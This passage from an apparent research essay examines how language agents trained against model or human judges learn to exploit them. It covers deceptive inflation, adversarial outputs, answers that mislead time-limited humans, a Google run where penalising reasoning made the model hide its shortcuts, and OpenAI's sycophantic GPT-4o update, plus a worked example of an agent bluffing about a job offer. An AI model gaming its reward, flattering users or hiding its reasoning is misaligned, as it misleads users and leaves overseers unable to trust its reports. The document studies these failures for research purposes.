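| Agent's choice | True average | Looks to a sceptical evaluator (10%) | Looks to a trusting evaluator (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2.00 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a detailed log | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Skip the package | 0.00 | 0.50 | 4.50 |

For the sceptical evaluator, a quiet success looks like 0.5 points and a failure like −1, which gives the average of −0.25. Training on this evaluator's preferences favours the detailed log, which is overjustification, since the agent gives up half a point of real value to prove that it did the work. The trusting evaluator's preferences favour skipping the package, because a silent log looks good and carries no risk of a visible error. This is deceptive inflation. (It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the trusting evaluator still slightly underestimates a quiet success.)

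Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The reason is short. By definition,

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$. So the judge must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, Bradley-Terry preferences and observations fully determined by what happened. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO, so it applies to a scoring model like iStar's to the extent that the rest of iStar's theory does. iStar's step rewards would then measure how much each step improves the trajectory's expected appearance.

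The trusting evaluator may have been right at first. If early versions of the agent rarely skipped the package, 90% of runs with a silent log could have been successes. After training, the agent always skips it and the log looks the same. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would make no error on average. To match this, the judge would have to update its beliefs as fast as the agent changes, and retraining the scoring model doesn't update them.

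Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account during training helps in some cases. In four small simulations where ordinary training led to the wrong action, training that accounted for those beliefs led to the best action in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But if the evaluator can't tell certain events apart, two different scores can produce identical preferences. This ambiguity can make it impossible to tell which policy is best, whereas potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

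A conversation judge has the full conversation, but it can't tell whether an agent's claims about another job offer are true, or whether the recruiter will resent the agent's pressure next month. Lang and colleagues' results suggest that training would favour unverifiable claims if the judge tends to accept them, and lengthy evidence of effort if it doesn't.

### Training against one judge and testing with another

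If an agent has learned the training judge's mistakes, its score from that judge should rise faster than its score from an independent one. Motwani and colleagues show this with a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write short stories. They trained it against a fixed list of criteria and tested it with a different judge, GPT-5.2. The stories improved at first, but the model's win rate against its untrained self levelled off within a few hundred steps, at roughly 55% to 65% over five training runs. The training reward kept climbing steadily until it was close to its maximum.

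Their method adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half of the total weight. The win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300, although the judge was a frozen copy of the untrained model. The method also replaces absolute scores with comparisons between stories, so comparing it with fixed criteria can't show how much the changing criteria contributed. On another writing benchmark, it scored only slightly higher than the fixed criteria (80.9 against 80.3). Because each task is a single story, the results also provide no evidence about step-level credit. The timing still matters for iStar, which trained on SOTOPIA for 800 iterations with a fixed goal score. Training step counts aren't strictly comparable between experiments, but a few hundred steps is well within those 800 iterations.

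Yu and colleagues had four other models score Sotopia-RL's conversations on the hard scenarios. The table compares the trained agent with the behaviour-cloned agent from which it started:

| Judge | Behaviour cloning | Sotopia-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.81 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 8.25 | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 7.35 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.75 | 0.92 |
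| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 8.05 | 0.86 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent didn't hack its reward. In the table, the gain is even larger under two of the other judges, so it probably doesn't depend on a quirk of GPT-4o alone. It could still come from a weakness that all five models share, such as accepting an agent's claim that it succeeded.

Human ratings give mixed evidence on whether the agent exploited the judge. Between *SOTOPIA-π* and Sotopia-RL, GPT-4o's average score rose by 0.97 points and the human average rose by 0.48, about half as much. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's rose from 0.67 to 0.87, whereas exploitation might be expected to lower it, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. Correlation also doesn't change if the judge adds the same amount to every score, and the amount by which GPT-4o's average exceeded the human average grew by half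 a point.

An agent can also learn to exploit its conversation partner. With GPT-4o as the judge throughout, Sotopia-RL beat behaviour cloning by 1.48 points when the partner was GPT-4o, 0.38 when it was DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 when it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This spread suggests that much of what the agent learned works only on some partners. Yu and colleagues, however, count the results as further evidence against reward hacking because every gain is positive.

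The study of reasoning judges by Liu, Yu and colleagues shows that model judges can agree and still be wrong. The models that got high ratings did so by learning to write adversarial outputs, which score highly with a judge without being better answers. These outputs also got high scores from the larger model that had supplied the judges' training labels, and on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that uses a model judge. A second model judge is therefore a useful check only if it doesn't share the first judge's weaknesses.

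People can be fooled as well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people with limited time evaluate answers whose correctness the researchers could check. Training made the answers no more correct, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

Training against a judge doesn't always end this way. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained only on GPT-5.4's verdicts did much better on unit tests not used in its training. But its tasks had concrete requirements, the judge was strong, and training lasted only 100 iterations. When the agent judged itself, its false-pass rate rose over training. Over-optimisation could explain the rise, but the agent's remaining failures may just have been harder to spot.

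### When the reward depends on written reasoning

In iStar, a step includes the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. If $z_t$ is the reasoning and $u_t$ the visible action or utterance, the step reward has two parts:

$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(z_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_t\mid h_t)} + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(u_t\mid h_t,z_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u_t\mid h_t,z_t)}$$

GRPO also changes the agent's reasoning, but if two conversations have the same result, their reasoning gets the same credit, whatever it contains. With iStar, two steps with the same utterance can get different rewards because the agent reasoned differently.

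Suppose the agent writes "I have no other offer, but I'll hint that I do" and then hints at one. The hint earns 0.3. If the scoring model gives each of the sentence's 20 tokens a probability 2% lower than the reference does, the sentence earns −0.4 with $\beta = 1$, and the step's total is −0.1. The agent could get 0.3 by making the same hint without writing the sentence, so training would discourage the admission more than the hint.

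Correct step rewards wouldn't do this. If the judge isn't shown the reasoning and later steps don't depend on it, two steps with the same utterance have the same value and should get the same total reward. The problem arises when the scoring model is trained on too few comparisons and learns accidental associations between phrases and results. Those associations could just as easily lead it to reward candid reasoning.

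Leaving the reasoning out of the reward creates other problems. If the reasoning ends with a decision to ask for $98,000, both models give the request a probability near 1, so the request earns almost no credit and the reasoning gets nearly all of it. The trainer could hide the reasoning from both models, but then the reference policy would no longer describe how the agent chooses its words.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. Terms related to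 hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled while disclosed ones fell by only about a tenth. The penalty therefore changed the model's writing far more than its actions. The comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused this.

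The Google run shows that a reward with access to the reasoning can make the reasoning less informative, but it did not test implicit step rewards. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so training discouraged the model from mentioning them. iStar's reward contains no such penalty, and its effect on candid reasoning depends on what the scoring model learns. To test iStar, researchers could train one agent with a reward that covers its reasoning and another with a reward that excludes it, then compare how often each discloses a shortcut that a checker can detect.

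Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which Anthropic made the same mistake as Google (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It warns that such training can hide misbehaviour from developers, and that later models may partly inherit the effect if they learn from an earlier model's reasoning. iStar would apply this pressure as part of its method rather than by accident.

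### A deployed model trained on user feedback

The best-known deployed case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the offline evaluations looked good and trial users seemed to like the model.

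The case shows, on a larger scale than any laboratory study, that people's approval can favour flattery, and that a trial which also measures approval may not reveal the problem. It is weaker evidence about preferences between whole trajectories, because users rated individual responses instead of comparing complete conversations about the same task. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings alone is uncertain.

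OpenAI's account provides no evidence about step credit, because it doesn't describe a reward divided among the turns of a conversation. A thumbs-up at turn 6 may reflect a compliment at turn 2 or a useful answer at turn 5. To find out whether implicit step rewards would have given most of the credit to the compliments, researchers would need the conversations, the ratings and a scoring model trained on them.
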